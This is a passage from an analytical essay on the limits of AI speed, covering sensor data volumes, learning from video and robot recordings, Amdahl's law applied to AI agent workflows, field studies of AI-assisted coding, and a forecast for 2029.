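Keeping what the cameras saw in the model's memory can also take more hardware than processing it. Each camera in the original example produces 921,600 tokens per hour. If the model stores 50,000 bytes for each token, about a fifth of what Llama 405B needs, an hour from one camera takes up 46 GB. An hour from a million cameras takes up 46 petabytes, the memory of 160,000 Rubin GPUs. An operator could avoid most of this memory use by having the model write short notes and discard the frames.

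### How much data real sensors produce

The detectors at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the particle accelerator at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, produce more data than physicists can store. Bunches of protons cross inside them tens of millions of times per second, and physicists call the record of one crossing an event. *Overview of the trigger and DAQ systems in CMS* (Trocino, 2025) reports that one detector, CMS, produces about 30 million events and 30 terabytes of data per second.

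CMS reduces this in two stages. Custom electronics examine coarse data from part of the detector and decide within 4 microseconds whether to pass an event to the second stage. They pass on about 110,000 events per second, or one in 270. A second filter then reduces these to roughly 10,000 per second. No language model could replace the first filter, since even Nvidia's demonstration at 10,996 tokens per second took 91 microseconds per token.

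Published figures for the share of events that survive vary. Trocino's numbers work out to one in 3,000. Traczyk, in *Smarter decisions at the speed of collisions*, gives one in 20,000, and BBC Science Focus' *CERN's trigger system* reports that the ATLAS detector records 1,000 events out of 40 million, or one in 40,000. Part of the gap may come from differences in what counts as keeping an event. The physicist Matt Strassler explains that CMS now saves rough records of many events that its second filter rejects, and that researchers have used them.

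The LHC experiments store only a tiny fraction of the data their detectors produce, about 90 petabytes per year according to CERN. Harris reports in *CERN hits one exabyte of stored experimental data from the LHC* that the total has reached a million terabytes. CMS alone would produce that much in a little over nine hours if it kept everything. The filters can discard so much because physicists have decided in advance which features make an event interesting. Someone who wants a model to discover unexpected patterns can't specify those features in advance, and may discard data the model needs.

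Cars produce much less data each, but there are many of them. Yole Group's *Camera modules reimagined* counts 7 billion camera modules shipped in 2024, including more than 250 million for vehicles. A car with eight full HD cameras, each producing video compressed to 5 million bits per second, would produce 18 GB per hour. A million such cars, each driven for an hour a day, would produce 18 petabytes per day, about 70 times what the LHC experiments store.

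The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile, which photographs the southern sky with a 3,200-megapixel camera, expects to collect about 20 terabytes of data per night. *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, from the robotics company Generalist, gives a rough indication for wearable cameras and robots. The company collected 270,000 hours of people and machines handling objects and had to compress "dozens of Petabytes" of data. If that means 30 petabytes, each hour produced about 110 GB before compression.

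| Source | Data per second while running |
|---|---|
| CMS detector, before filtering | 30,000 GB |
| ATLAS detector, after filtering | 1.3 GB |
| Rubin Observatory, over a ten-hour night | 0.6 GB |
| One of Generalist's recordings, before compression | 0.03 GB |
| Car with eight cameras, after compression | 0.005 GB |

### Whether sensors will outgrow human perception

The forecast that sensors will produce far more data than humanity can perceive appears in the *Interim Report for the Decadal Plan for Semiconductors* (2020) from the Semiconductor Research Corporation, which organizes research for chip companies. The report cites forecasts of about 45 trillion sensors in 2032, producing more than 10^27 bytes per year. It converts this to roughly 10^20 bits per second, about 1,000 times the roughly 10^17 it gives for the senses of all people together.

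The corporation estimates that one person's senses take in 8.75 million bits per second, which comes to 7 × 10^16 for 8 billion people. But the result depends on where in the body we measure. If we instead use a billion bits per second for each person, the rounded figure for the light-sensitive cells of one eye, humanity takes in 8 × 10^18 bits per second, and sensors produce about 12 times as much rather than 1,000 times.

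The forecast for sensor data is harder to defend. Dividing 10^27 bytes by 45 trillion sensors gives 22 terabytes per sensor per year, or 5.6 million bits per second, which is as much data as a continuous high-definition video stream. Most sensors measure things such as temperature, pressure or movement. A thermometer that records two bytes every second produces 63 megabytes per year, about 1/350,000 of the forecast average.

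The forecast of 45 trillion sensors by 2032 also looks out of reach. TechInsights' *Global IoT Sensor Forecasts 2018-2033* (2026) puts sales of sensors for connected devices at 22 billion in 2025. If every sensor lasted ten years and sales had always been that high, 220 billion would be in use, and that number would have to more than double every year to reach the forecast. IoT Analytics' *State of enterprise IoT* (2026) counts 21.1 billion connected devices at the end of 2025, 13 percent more than a year before, and Transforma Insights expects 48 billion by 2035. These counts leave out some sensors, including many in phones and in machines without a network connection, but for the forecast to be right, they would have to leave out more than 99 percent of all sensors.

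Earlier predictions of the same kind failed too. In *Sensor Visionary Dr. Janusz Bryzek Gives Us An Exclusive Peek* (Dirjish, 2015), the sensor entrepreneur Janusz Bryzek expected growth to a trillion sensors by 2025 and mentioned a forecast of 100 trillion by 2030. He also reported that some people expected 10^27 bytes of sensor data by 2025, the same figure the Semiconductor Research Corporation gives for 2032. Bryzek warned that sensors would need to become a hundred times cheaper, which he hoped to achieve by printing them. *Yottabytes and the Data Analysis Challenge* (Aftergood, 2009) describes a still earlier extrapolation by a panel of US defence advisers, in which data production reached the range of 10^24 bytes by 2015, though the panel called this hypothetical.

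Counting only cameras gives a better estimate. If makers ship 7 billion a year and each lasts five years, about 35 billion are in use. If every camera ran constantly at 5 million bits per second, together they would produce 1.75 × 10^17 bits per second, somewhat more than the corporation's figure for all human senses. Without compression, they would produce about 300 times as much, or 5 × 10^19, which is not so far from the forecast. But compressed video is the fairer comparison, because the figure for the human senses describes data the body has already compressed. Actual output is also lower, because most phone cameras are off nearly all the time.

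The U.S. Department of Energy (2022) restated the projection as more than 1,000 times what humans could consume. That understates the gap if "consume" means pay attention to. At 10 bits per second each, 8 billion people can act on only 8 × 10^10 bits per second, which is the output of 16,000 video streams at 5 million bits per second each. Machines passed this threshold long ago, so the comparison doesn't depend on a forecast of trillions of sensors.

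Slides from the Semiconductor Industry Association's *Future Analog Electronics and Intelligent Sensing* (2021) describe much of this data as redundant and unused. They give the example of speech, which carries about 39 bits of information per second but takes up several hundred thousand bits per second in a digital recording. The Semiconductor Research Corporation asked for $600 million a year in research money to develop circuits that would shrink sensor data by a factor of 100,000 before sending it anywhere, so it had a reason to stress how much data there would be. Answering questions after the presentation, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2021) added that capturing, moving and storing everything in the hope that a machine will find a use for it uses a lot of power.

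### How recordings and simulators get around the clock

A live sensor supplies only one hour of data per hour, no matter how many chips are available to process it. Training on recordings avoids this limit because they can be processed faster than real time. Generalist's system processes 6.85 years of recorded experience per day of training, about 2,500 times real time. At that rate, one pass through its 270,000 hours of recordings takes four and a half days.

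Collecting the recordings took much longer than training on them. In late 2025, Generalist reported more than 10,000 new hours per week, the equivalent of 60 devices running day and night. The system could train on a week's recordings in four hours. Generalist's *GEN-1* reports that the collection had passed half a million hours by April 2026, which fits a rate of about 10,000 hours a week for the five months in between. That rate depends on the number of devices, so adding chips would not raise it.

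Recording in parallel produces more data, and more varied data, but doesn't make any single process finish sooner. A thousand cameras in separate wheat fields record a thousand hours of growth every hour, but a researcher who wants to know how a new variety ripens still has to wait for the season to end. Throughput and stream speed differ in the same way in a language model.

Changing a video's playback speed can reveal detail that viewers miss at normal speed. *Ultra Instinct*, an essay written at the robot maker 1X, points out that fast hand movements contain many small decisions that become visible in slow motion, and that plants appear to act with purpose in time-lapse. Existing video may therefore contain more to learn from than its running time suggests, though changing the speed can't add events that nobody recorded.

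A simulator can produce new events faster than the world does. If a program simulates 4,000 robots at five times real speed, it generates 20,000 hours of experience, or more than two years, every hour. Each robot still runs only five times faster than real time, so learning from an outcome that arrives after a month takes six days. Ai, Dai and colleagues trained one control program in simulation on about 1,000 robot bodies, including two-legged, four-legged and six-legged machines, and it then worked on real robots without further training. Walking suits this method because the physics of rigid limbs is well understood. A program trained in a simulator that gets friction, cloth or human behaviour wrong will quickly learn those errors.

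A model used on live data also has to keep up with real time. *Ultra Instinct* estimates that people decide where to look and move about ten times per second, while chat models respond once or twice per second. In a tenth of a second, a stream at 54 tokens per second produces five tokens, and one at 750 produces 75. The essay also notes that no existing method can reduce the billion bits per second entering a person's senses to a manageable number of tokens in real time.

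### What video has taught models

V-JEPA 2 is a good test of learning by watching, because its first stage of training uses more than a million hours of internet video and no labels. The model predicts hidden parts of a clip, and the training software compares its prediction with another network's summary of those parts, not with their pixels. Guessing the position of every leaf on a tree therefore doesn't improve the model's score. *World Models* (2026), a survey, describes this as a shift from generating the future to predicting the parts of it that matter.

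The finished model scored 77.3 percent on a standard test of recognizing movements. In a test based on kitchen videos, its five best guesses included the person's next action about 40 percent of the time, a 44 percent improvement on the previous record.

Assran and colleagues also measured what each change to the training contributed to average accuracy on six tests:

| Change | Gain in percentage points |
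|---|---|
| 22 million videos and images instead of 2 million | 1.0 |
| 1 billion weights instead of 300 million | 1.5 |
| 252,000 training steps instead of 90,000 | 0.8 |
| Longer clips and sharper images | 0.7 |

The improvements brought the average to 88.2 percent. Using eleven times as much data added only one point, but both models in that comparison trained for the same number of steps. The larger collection only made the training video more varied, so the experiment doesn't show what eleven times as much training on fresh video would achieve.

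Filtering the data helped more than adding to it. A model trained on a filtered version of a large YouTube collection scored 1.4 points higher than one trained on the whole collection. But the filter selected scenes resembling four sets of videos, three of which belong to the six tests, so some of the gain probably came from training on material similar to the tests. Clips longer than 64 frames (16 seconds) did not improve results further on these tests, which mostly involve short actions.

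The model could not control a robot from watching alone, so the researchers added a second network and trained it on 62 hours of recordings from a robot arm, including the gripper's position in every frame. The network learned to predict how the scene would change after a given movement. To carry out a task, it receives a picture of the goal, predicts the results of many sequences of movements, and chooses the sequence whose predicted result is closest to the picture. The arm makes the first movement in that sequence, the camera takes a new image, and the process repeats.

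With this method, the arm picked up and placed objects in two laboratories that were not in the training data. In three tests of reaching for a point, it came within 4 centimetres. For more complicated tasks, it needed intermediate pictures showing the object in the gripper and then near its destination. The success rates are based on ten attempts per task. Training on 16,000 hours of plain video for each hour with recorded actions was evidently enough for simple handling, but people had already broken the longer tasks into steps.

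### What robots and cars have taught models

Generalist's results offer the strongest claim that more physical experience reliably produces better robots. The company reports that its GEN-0 models follow a power law, in which the error in predicting the next movement is

L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

where D is the amount of training data and D_c and α are constants fitted to the results. If α were 0.1, for example, ten times the data would cut the error by about 21 percent. Growing from half a million hours to five million at 10,000 hours a week would take more than eight years, so progress along such a curve depends on collecting data faster.

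Generalist found that models with 1 billion weights soon stopped improving, while those with 7 billion kept improving with more data. It also concluded that data quality and diversity matter more than volume. Its supporting table shows prediction errors that differ by less than 5 percent across eight datasets, but it doesn't give the datasets' sizes, so readers can't check the claim about volume.

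The company's next model, GEN-1, reached an average success rate of 99 percent, compared with 64 percent for GEN-0 and 19 percent for a model with no earlier training. The averages match the three tasks for which Generalist gives separate results:

| Task | No earlier training | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuum cleaners | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
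| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

GEN-1 also folds a box in about 12 seconds, compared with 34 for earlier models. It first learned from devices worn by people doing everyday work, with no robot data, and then needed about one hour of robot data for each task. If independent tests confirm this, it will be important, because people who wear sensors at work far outnumber robots.

These are a company's own figures for tasks it selected, and Generalist acknowledges that GEN-1 doesn't reach 99 percent on everything it has tried. The jump from 64 to 99 percent can't be attributed to data alone, because GEN-1 had more computing power, a better training method and practice through trial and error, as well as roughly twice as many hours of data as GEN-0. The comparison with the untrained model is better evidence of the value of data, since the same GEN-0 design went from 19 to 64 percent when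 it began with the recorded experience.

Driving data have an advantage over most video because a car records the driver's actions together with the scene and what happened next. Researchers at the driverless taxi company Waymo trained a model on 500,000 hours of driving and reported in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025) that its performance improved as a power law of training computation. Driving in simulation also improved as predictions improved. The model predicted the paths of vehicles and pedestrians, so the result is better evidence about driving logs than about raw camera images.

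Scaling laws have held for physical data within the ranges tested, but they mostly describe errors in predicting the next movement. We can't tell from a smooth fall in that error when a robot becomes reliable enough to work unsupervised. In Generalist's trials, success rates were highest when training combined the large general collection with more than 550 hours of practice data for the tasks being tested.

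### Is experience the next main source of learning?

Yann LeCun, one of the researchers behind V-JEPA 2, has argued for years that text is too narrow a source for AI to learn from. In 2024, he estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and receives about 20 megabytes per second through the optic nerves. At 3,600 seconds per hour, that comes to about 1.15 × 10^15 bytes. This is about 50 times the text used to train a large language model of the time, which was about 2 × 10^13 bytes, more than a person could read in many lifetimes.

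The calculation is sound within its limits, but V-JEPA 2 makes it less persuasive. The model's million hours of training video is more than 60 times as long as the child has been awake. Even at four small frames per second, the video amounts to 2.8 × 10^15 bytes before compression, over twice the child's total. A model can therefore take in more visual data than a four-year-old and still need help to move a cup. The child also has a body, with which it can push the cup and find out what happens, and perhaps a better way of learning.

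In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton expect useful human-written data to run out in important fields, and they want AI agents to learn mainly from the results of their own actions over long periods. Their main example is AlphaProof, a mathematics system from Google DeepMind. It started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more by trial and error, with a program checking each one.

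The experience Silver and Sutton describe can come from software, mathematics or a laboratory, as long as the agent acts and receives a result it can trust. Their argument gives little support to the idea, often drawn from it, that the world's sensors are a vast store of training data. A camera above a street records what happened, but not what would have happened if somebody had acted differently.

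Critics of sensor data also point to redundancy. Successive frames from a fixed camera are nearly identical, and a model learns almost nothing from a second hour of video of an empty corridor, whereas text contains what people thought worth writing down. LeCun's side reasonably answers that a model learns by predicting one part of its input from another, which is possible only if the parts are related. Completely unpredictable data would contain the most bits and teach a model the least. But this explains only why redundancy within a scene is useful, such as the way a ball's position depends on where it was a moment ago, and not why a thousandth hour of the corridor would be.

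I find the case for recorded action stronger than that for passive video. Sixty-two hours of recordings with known gripper positions turned a video model into one that could plan, and Generalist's half a million hours record what people's hands were doing. Such recordings have clearly improved physical skills, but so far there is much less evidence that they improve the reasoning, programming or research abilities that most claims about fast AI depend on.

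Cameras could record enough video to match the 41 trillion tokens of the large training run described earlier. At one frame per second and 256 tokens per frame, that would take 44 million hours of recording. At Generalist's rate of 10,000 hours a week, it would take 85 years, but 100,000 people wearing cameras for eight hours a day could do it in eight weeks. Nobody knows how many video tokens it would take to teach a model as much as one token of text.

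## Allowing for delays outside the model

A language model that writes a program usually has to run it, and one that proposes an experiment has to wait for the result. Faster chips for the model shorten only the time it spends reading and writing. To estimate how much sooner a whole task ends, we need to know what share of the total time the model spent reading and writing before the speedup.

### Splitting a task into parts

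If the steps follow one another, the total time is

task time = model calls × delay before the first token + tokens / stream speed + tool calls × time per call + other waiting

The delay before the first token includes time for the network, any queue and reading the prompt. The last term covers time spent on people, laboratory work and anything else away from the computer. An agent that keeps writing while a test runs will finish in less time than the sum gives. *Multi-Objective Scheduling of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Workflows in Cloud Computing* (2026) uses a similar sum for AI agents and multiplies each tool's delay by its number of calls.

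Suppose an agent repairs a program. It calls the model 40 times and generates 20,000 tokens, with a one-second delay before each response. It also performs 30 file operations that take half a second each and runs the program's tests five times, which takes a minute per run.

| Part of the task | Seconds at 54 tokens per second | Seconds at 750 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Generating tokens | 370 | 27 |
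| Delays before the first token | 40 | 40 |
| File operations | 15 | 15 |
| Tests | 300 | 300 |
| Total | 725 | 382 |

Tokens arrive 14 times as fast, but the repair finishes only 1.9 times as fast. If a colleague then spends ten minutes checking it, the speedup falls to 1.35 times.

A human programmer has to wait for the tests too, so shared waiting also changes the comparison with people. Let H be the person's own working time, A the AI system's, and W the waiting they share:

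speed ratio = (H + W) / (A + W)

In the earlier ten-minute problem, the model at 750 tokens per second was 22.5 times as fast as the person. If each also needed five minutes of tests, the ratio would fall to 2.75. As W grows, the ratio approaches 1 however fast the model is.

### Applying Amdahl's law to Ultrafast

*GDPval* (2025) introduced a set of tasks from paid professional work, with which OpenAI compares its models' quality, speed and cost with those of human experts. Cerebras ran GDPval tasks in July 2026, and Er reports that GPT-5.6 Sol finished them 5.6 times as fast on Ultrafast, with no loss of quality. If tokens came 14 times as fast, Amdahl's law gives the share of the original time that went on generating them. Solving it for that share p, with S as the speed-up of the whole task and s as the speed-up of the tokens:

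p = (1 − 1/S) / (1 − 1/s) = (1 − 1/5.6) / (1 − 1/14) = 0.885

Generation would then have taken about 88 percent of the original time. The other 11.5 percent would remain even if generating tokens took no time, so the tasks could never finish more than 1/0.115, or about 8.7, times as fast.

This is only an illustration, because the two speed-ups may have different baselines. OpenAI compares Ultrafast with its Standard service and says "up to" 14 times. Er's post says that Cerebras ran both versions in OpenAI's programming tool Codex at medium reasoning effort, but doesn't name the service that the slower version used. The result is sensitive to this:

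| Actual speed-up of the tokens | Share of time spent generating | Largest possible speed-up of the task |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 88% | 8.7 |
| 10 | 91% | 11.5 |
| 7 | 96% | 24 |
| 5.6 | 100% | no limit |

The last row is possible on paper. OpenAI's Fast mode runs at up to 2.5 times the Standard speed, and 14 divided by 2.5 is exactly 5.6. If Cerebras used Fast mode as its baseline, whole tasks sped up as much as token generation did. The match may be a coincidence, since an agent in Codex also opens files and runs programs, which takes time at any token speed.

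If the first row is right, Ultrafast already provides most of the gain available from faster generation. Delays outside generation, which were 11.5 percent of the task's original time, are now 65 percent of the time that remains. Doubling the token speed would raise the task's speed-up from 5.6 to 6.8, while halving the other delays instead would raise it to 8.3.

Cerebras also timed 2,500 difficult exam questions. GPT-5.6 Sol on Ultrafast took 11 hours and 11 minutes, and Claude Fable 5 took 78 hours and 27 minutes. The times differed by a factor of seven and the token speeds by a factor of 11. The difference between these factors can't be attributed to Amdahl's law, because the two models may need different numbers of tokens for the same question.

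### Where AI agents spend their time

When measured directly, the share of time spent outside the model varies widely between kinds of work. Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, timed ten kinds of agent and found that in five of them, tools and other components took at least as much time as the language model. For an agent that operates a computer desktop, the desktop accounted for over 70 percent of the time. For one that does machine-learning research, running the experiments took 90 percent.

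*AgentCgroup* (2026) reports that coding agents spent 40 to 45 percent of their time in the model and 31 to 48 percent on starting up. *AgentLens* (2026) compares frameworks, the software that connects a model to its tools, and reports that waiting for the model took 47 percent of the time in Agno and 78 percent in Swarm. Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Workload Characterization*, found less time outside the model. On general assistant tasks, tools took up to 28.7 percent of the time, mostly for searching and reading the web. Part of this difference comes from hardware, because Yuan and colleagues ran their models on two H100-type GPUs, and when a model runs slowly, tools take up a smaller share of the total time.

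Amdahl's law turns these shares into speed-ups:

| Work | Model's share of the time | Speed-up with tokens 14 times as fast | Limit with instant tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research (Chang and colleagues) | at most 10% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Operating a desktop (Chang and colleagues) | at most 30% | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Coding, including start-up (*AgentCgroup*) | 40–45% | 1.6–1.7 | 1.7–1.8 |
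| Agno framework (*AgentLens*) | 47% | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| Assistant tasks (Yuan and colleagues) | about 71% | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Swarm framework (*AgentLens*) | 78% | 3.6 | 4.5 |

One of Chang and colleagues' experiments can be used to check the method. Their literature-search agent used a slow model for writing and summarizing, and the whole workload took 14.0 hours, 49 percent of it in language models. They then switched to a model that generates tokens 2.43 times as fast. Amdahl's law gives 14.0 × (0.51 + 0.49/2.43), or 10.0 hours, and the measured time was also 10.0 hours.

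The agreement is partly luck, because two deviations from the prediction cancelled out. A third model, which planned the searches, stayed the same, and the time spent in language models fell by a factor of only 1.8. Time outside the models also fell, from about 7.1 hours to 6.2. Even so, the total was much closer to the prediction than to the 5.8 hours expected from token speed alone.

A share of time measured on one task may not hold for another. With the same agent software, the model took up to 90 percent of the time on some kinds of request, and tools took up to 84 percent on others. The share also depends on the operator's settings. When Chang and colleagues raised the batch size for the desktop agent from one to four, each token took 30 milliseconds instead of 7, and the model replaced the desktop as the slowest part.

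Real users add long pauses. In one day's records of 35,037 sessions with a commercial coding agent, a model or tool was working for only 20 percent of the median session. Most pauses lasted between one and ten minutes, often because the agent needed an approval or a new instruction, and some lasted overnight. If both the model and the tools became instant, the median session would finish only 1.25 times as fast. But a user who leaves a session open over lunch isn't necessarily waiting for it, so this figure understates the benefit of speed to someone in a hurry.

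### What happened in software development

Many programmers now use these agents, and two large field studies show how their software output changed. Both measured throughput, the output per developer, rather than how long one piece of software takes to produce.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a medium-sized software company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their output within a year. Output was measured by the number of pull requests, proposed changes to a program that colleagues normally check before accepting. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

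Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. Some of that rise might have happened without AI, so He et al. compared developers' output before and after they started using AI, relative to colleagues whose use did not change in the same months. Their preferred estimate is that using AI multiplied output by 1.46. Two stricter methods gave gains of only about 14 and 18 percent, neither significant at the 5 percent level, though He et al. argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with practice. The size of the effect remains uncertain because developers did not choose at random when to start using AI.

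Code review did not keep up with code writing: the company's pull requests grew 3.1-fold but its reviewers only 1.5-fold, which doubled the load on each reviewer. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share reviewed by an AI system rose from about 19 to 84 percent. Pull requests labelled as AI-written also took 22 percent longer from first saved change to acceptance or rejection than others of similar size by the same author in the same month. The company produced more changes per month even though AI-written changes took longer to be accepted or rejected.

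The company was an unusually favourable case because it had many new projects and no limits on AI use. He and colleagues regard their estimates as an upper bound for the industry.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They matched each new user of an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. Among developers who had adopted autocomplete and both kinds of coding agent, the effect shrank at each step towards a finished product:

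| Measure | Increase |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | about 17-fold |
| Saved sets of changes (commits) | 180% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Published versions (releases) | 30% |

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a production model in which human work and AI output are hard to substitute for each other. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. (At zero, extra AI output would be useless without extra human work.) For one stage where AI output X and human effort H count equally, that elasticity gives

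output = (½ × X^(−3) + ½ × H^(−3))^(−1/3)

Output is 1 when X and H are both 1. If X rises to 2.8 and H stays the same, output rises to 1.24. Even with unlimited X, output would reach only the cube root of 2, or about 1.26. Amdahl's law corresponds to an elasticity of 0.5, which with equal shares would allow output to double. The estimate therefore implies a tighter bottleneck than time shares alone would.

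Releases are an imperfect measure of finished work, because a developer can put three times as many changes into each one. The 30 percent may therefore understate how much new software reached users. But Demirer and colleagues found no increase in the total use of new apps in any of the four app marketplaces they examined. Users may not want most of the additional apps, in which case removing the human bottleneck wouldn't help much either.

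### Laboratories, factories and robots

Some steps in physical work take a fixed time that no computer can shorten. A fast-growing bacterium divides about every 20 minutes, while many human cell lines take about a day. Growing a thousand cells into a million takes ten doublings, which is a little over three hours for the bacteria and about ten days for the human cells. A clinical trial that measures five-year survival can't report that result until five years after its last patient joined. Doctors can sometimes use an earlier sign, such as a shrinking tumour, but somebody first has to show that it predicts survival.

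Suppose an experiment involves growing a culture for two weeks, and a scientist spends a total of eight hours thinking before and after. If an AI system did that thinking in 21 minutes, the experiment would finish 2 percent sooner.

Machine cycles are shorter but just as hard to speed up. A moulded plastic part has to cool before the machine can release it, and cooling time grows with the square of the wall's thickness. A redesign that halves the wall thickness cuts the cooling time to a quarter.

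For a robot arm, the limit is force. An arm that accelerates at a for half of a distance d and brakes for the other half needs

time = 2 × √(d/a)

At 10 metres per second squared, roughly the acceleration of a falling object, a movement of one metre takes 0.63 seconds. Making it ten times as fast takes 100 times the acceleration, which puts 100 times the force on the arm and whatever it holds. Better control can still remove pauses and fumbling, as it probably did for Generalist's box-folding robots, but only until the arm is always moving as fast as it safely can.

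Automated laboratories have mostly shortened the time between experiments. In 2020, a mobile robot at the University of Liverpool carried out 688 chemistry experiments in eight days, or 86 a day, while a search program used the earlier results to choose each batch. The robot worked through most of the night and handled many samples together, but it did not speed up the reactions themselves.

### AI research and the competition for chips

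AI research faces such limits too, because its experiments run on the same scarce chips as the models that plan them. Suppose a laboratory has 10,000 chips for research, or 1.68 million chip-hours a week, and a typical experiment uses 1,000 chips for a day, or 24,000 chip-hours. The laboratory can run 70 experiments a week. If its researchers now design 35 a week, faster thinking can at most double that number. If the models that plan experiments take up a fifth of the chips, the laboratory can run only 56.

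Running each experiment on more chips would finish it sooner but leave fewer chips for the others. To get more out of the same chips, researchers have to choose better experiments or make them smaller. If each experiment were a hundredth the size, they could run 7,000 a week, but a method that works in a small model sometimes fails in a large one.

OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments with AI agents. According to The Rundown AI, experiments per active researcher reached a record in August, but the researchers also had more computing power, so it's hard to tell how much the agents contributed. More than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention.

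In its announcement of Ultrafast, OpenAI describes researchers who start a batch of experiments in the evening and read the results the next morning. It expects faster tokens to allow several such rounds in one working day. That is plausible when an experiment consists mainly of running a language model, but faster tokens would not shorten a ten-hour training run.

### Redesigning the work around a fast model

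Amdahl's law assumes that everything except the faster part stays the same. People who expect large speed-ups reply that organizations will change the rest too, by cutting overhead, running experiments in parallel or in simulation, choosing more informative experiments, and no longer waiting for people. The evidence for this is good for some delays and weak for others.

The evidence that delays outside the model can be shortened is strongest for software. OpenAI's *Speeding up agentic workflows with WebSockets* describes how engineers cut the wait for the first token by close to 45 percent, mainly by storing repeated work and skipping intermediate services. That was still too slow for Codex-Spark, a small, fast model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark* reports that they cut the overhead of each round trip by 80 percent by keeping a connection open between requests and making further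 changes. These are the company's own figures, but the fix is ordinary and easy to believe.

Tools can also get faster. Chang and colleagues gave coding agents between 8 and 96 processor cores and found that, with enough cores, running programs stopped being the slowest part. Storing search results for reuse cut total search time by 19 percent. In *AgentCgroup*'s coding study, an operator who kept everything ready could avoid most of the start-up time. Tools would then take an average of 20 percent of the remaining time with one model and 35 percent with the other. The limit on the speed-up would rise from below 2 times to about 5 times with the first model and 3 times with the second.

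Such changes would greatly speed up the program repair described earlier. If five machines shared each test run evenly and the delays before the first token halved, the repair on Ultrafast would take 122 seconds instead of 382, making it six times as fast as the original instead of 1.9 times. But the same changes would cut the slower service's time from 725 seconds to 465, so the faster tokens would account for a factor of 3.8.

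Running experiments in parallel speeds up a search, but often by much less than the number of experiments run at once. Suppose a researcher wants the lowest effective dose out of 1,024 possible ones, and each test takes two weeks. If the researcher runs one test at a time, each test halves the range, so the search takes ten rounds, or 20 weeks. With 31 tests at once, each round cuts the range to 1/32, so the search takes two rounds, or four weeks. This is five times as fast, but it takes 62 tests instead of ten.

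Better choices would cut the number of rounds further. The Liverpool robot is encouraging, since its final mixtures were about six times as active as its first ones, but we can't tell from this how many more experiments a good human chemist would have needed. Simulation can remove some physical waiting, as with the walking robots described earlier. But for living cells and patients, somebody still has to check the simulator against real ones, and that check takes as long as the experiment the simulation was meant to replace.

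Organizations are already removing people from some of these steps. At the company that He and colleagues studied, output grew 3.1-fold because reviewers spent less effort on each change and AI systems took over part of the checking. It could have grown only 1.5-fold if people had needed to review every change at their old pace. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61 percent of agent-written pull requests in popular GitHub projects, though people may have checked some of them without leaving a comment.

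*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organizations that develop AI or run large AI projects. People reviewed about 80 percent of the pull requests with no sign of AI use, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically about 8 percentage points lower. Among developers who each ran many agents, the review rate fell below 30 percent. People had reviewed only about half of those developers' work in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so the agents don't account for the whole gap.

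It's less clear what downsides this speed has. He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that developers later had to undo, but they point out that this measure misses many defects and outages, as well as code that becomes hard to maintain. I would therefore count human review as a delay that organizations can remove, though nobody has yet measured the downsides well.

### Which delays shrink with better hardware

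The sizes below are rough, and those for physical processes vary a great deal. "Hardware" here means faster or more numerous computer chips.

| Delay | Typical size | Does it shrink with hardware? |
|---|---|---|
| Generating 20,000 tokens | 27 seconds to 6 minutes | Yes |
| Network round trip to a server 5,000 km away | At least 0.05 seconds | No, light in the fibre sets the minimum |
| Software overhead per model call | Fractions of a second to seconds | Partly, redesign helps more |
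| Compilers and tests | Seconds to hours | Yes, as far as the work divides |
| Human approval or instruction | Mostly 1 to 10 minutes, sometimes overnight | No, but organizations can skip it |
| AI training experiment | Hours to months | Yes, unless researchers run larger ones instead |
| One robot movement | About a second | No, force sets the minimum |
| One doubling of a cell culture | 20 minutes to a day or more | No |
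| Clinical follow-up | Months to years | No |
| Building a large data centre | 8 months to over 3 years | No |

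## Making a dated forecast and checking published ones

A forecast of AI speed has to name a task, a service and a date. Take a job that keeps a skilled person busy for eight hours. How much sooner could an AI system finish it at the end of 2029? Two formulas combine the steps:

stream speed in 2029 = present stream speed × hardware gain × software gain

speed ratio = (H + W) / (N / stream speed + W)

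As before, H is the person's own working time, and W is the waiting time that the person and the model share. N is the number of tokens the model needs to finish a job, including tokens from failed attempts.

### An estimate for the end of 2029

The inputs and results in this table are my own estimate.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present stream speed (tokens per second) | 54 | 200 | 750 |
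| Hardware gain over three years | 1.3 | 2 | 5 |
| Software gain over three years | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Stream speed at the end of 2029 | 70 | 600 | 7,500 |
| Tokens for the job | 3 million | 1 million | 300,000 |
| Time spent generating them | 11.9 hours | 28 minutes | 40 seconds |
| Speed ratio without waiting | 0.7 | 17 | 720 |
| Shared waiting | 2 hours | 30 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Speed ratio for the whole job | 0.7 | 9 | 86 |

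The low and high present speeds are those of GPT-5.6 Sol on Standard and Ultrafast. The central speed is their geometric mean, which is a little faster than the fast modes that companies sold in 2026. The low hardware gain assumes faster HBM and unchanged synchronization delays. The high gain is close to the 5.4-fold speedup that HBM4 and much shorter delays together gave for Llama 405B. For software, speculative decoding often doubles the speed, but many services may already use it, and developers may use any gain to run larger models.

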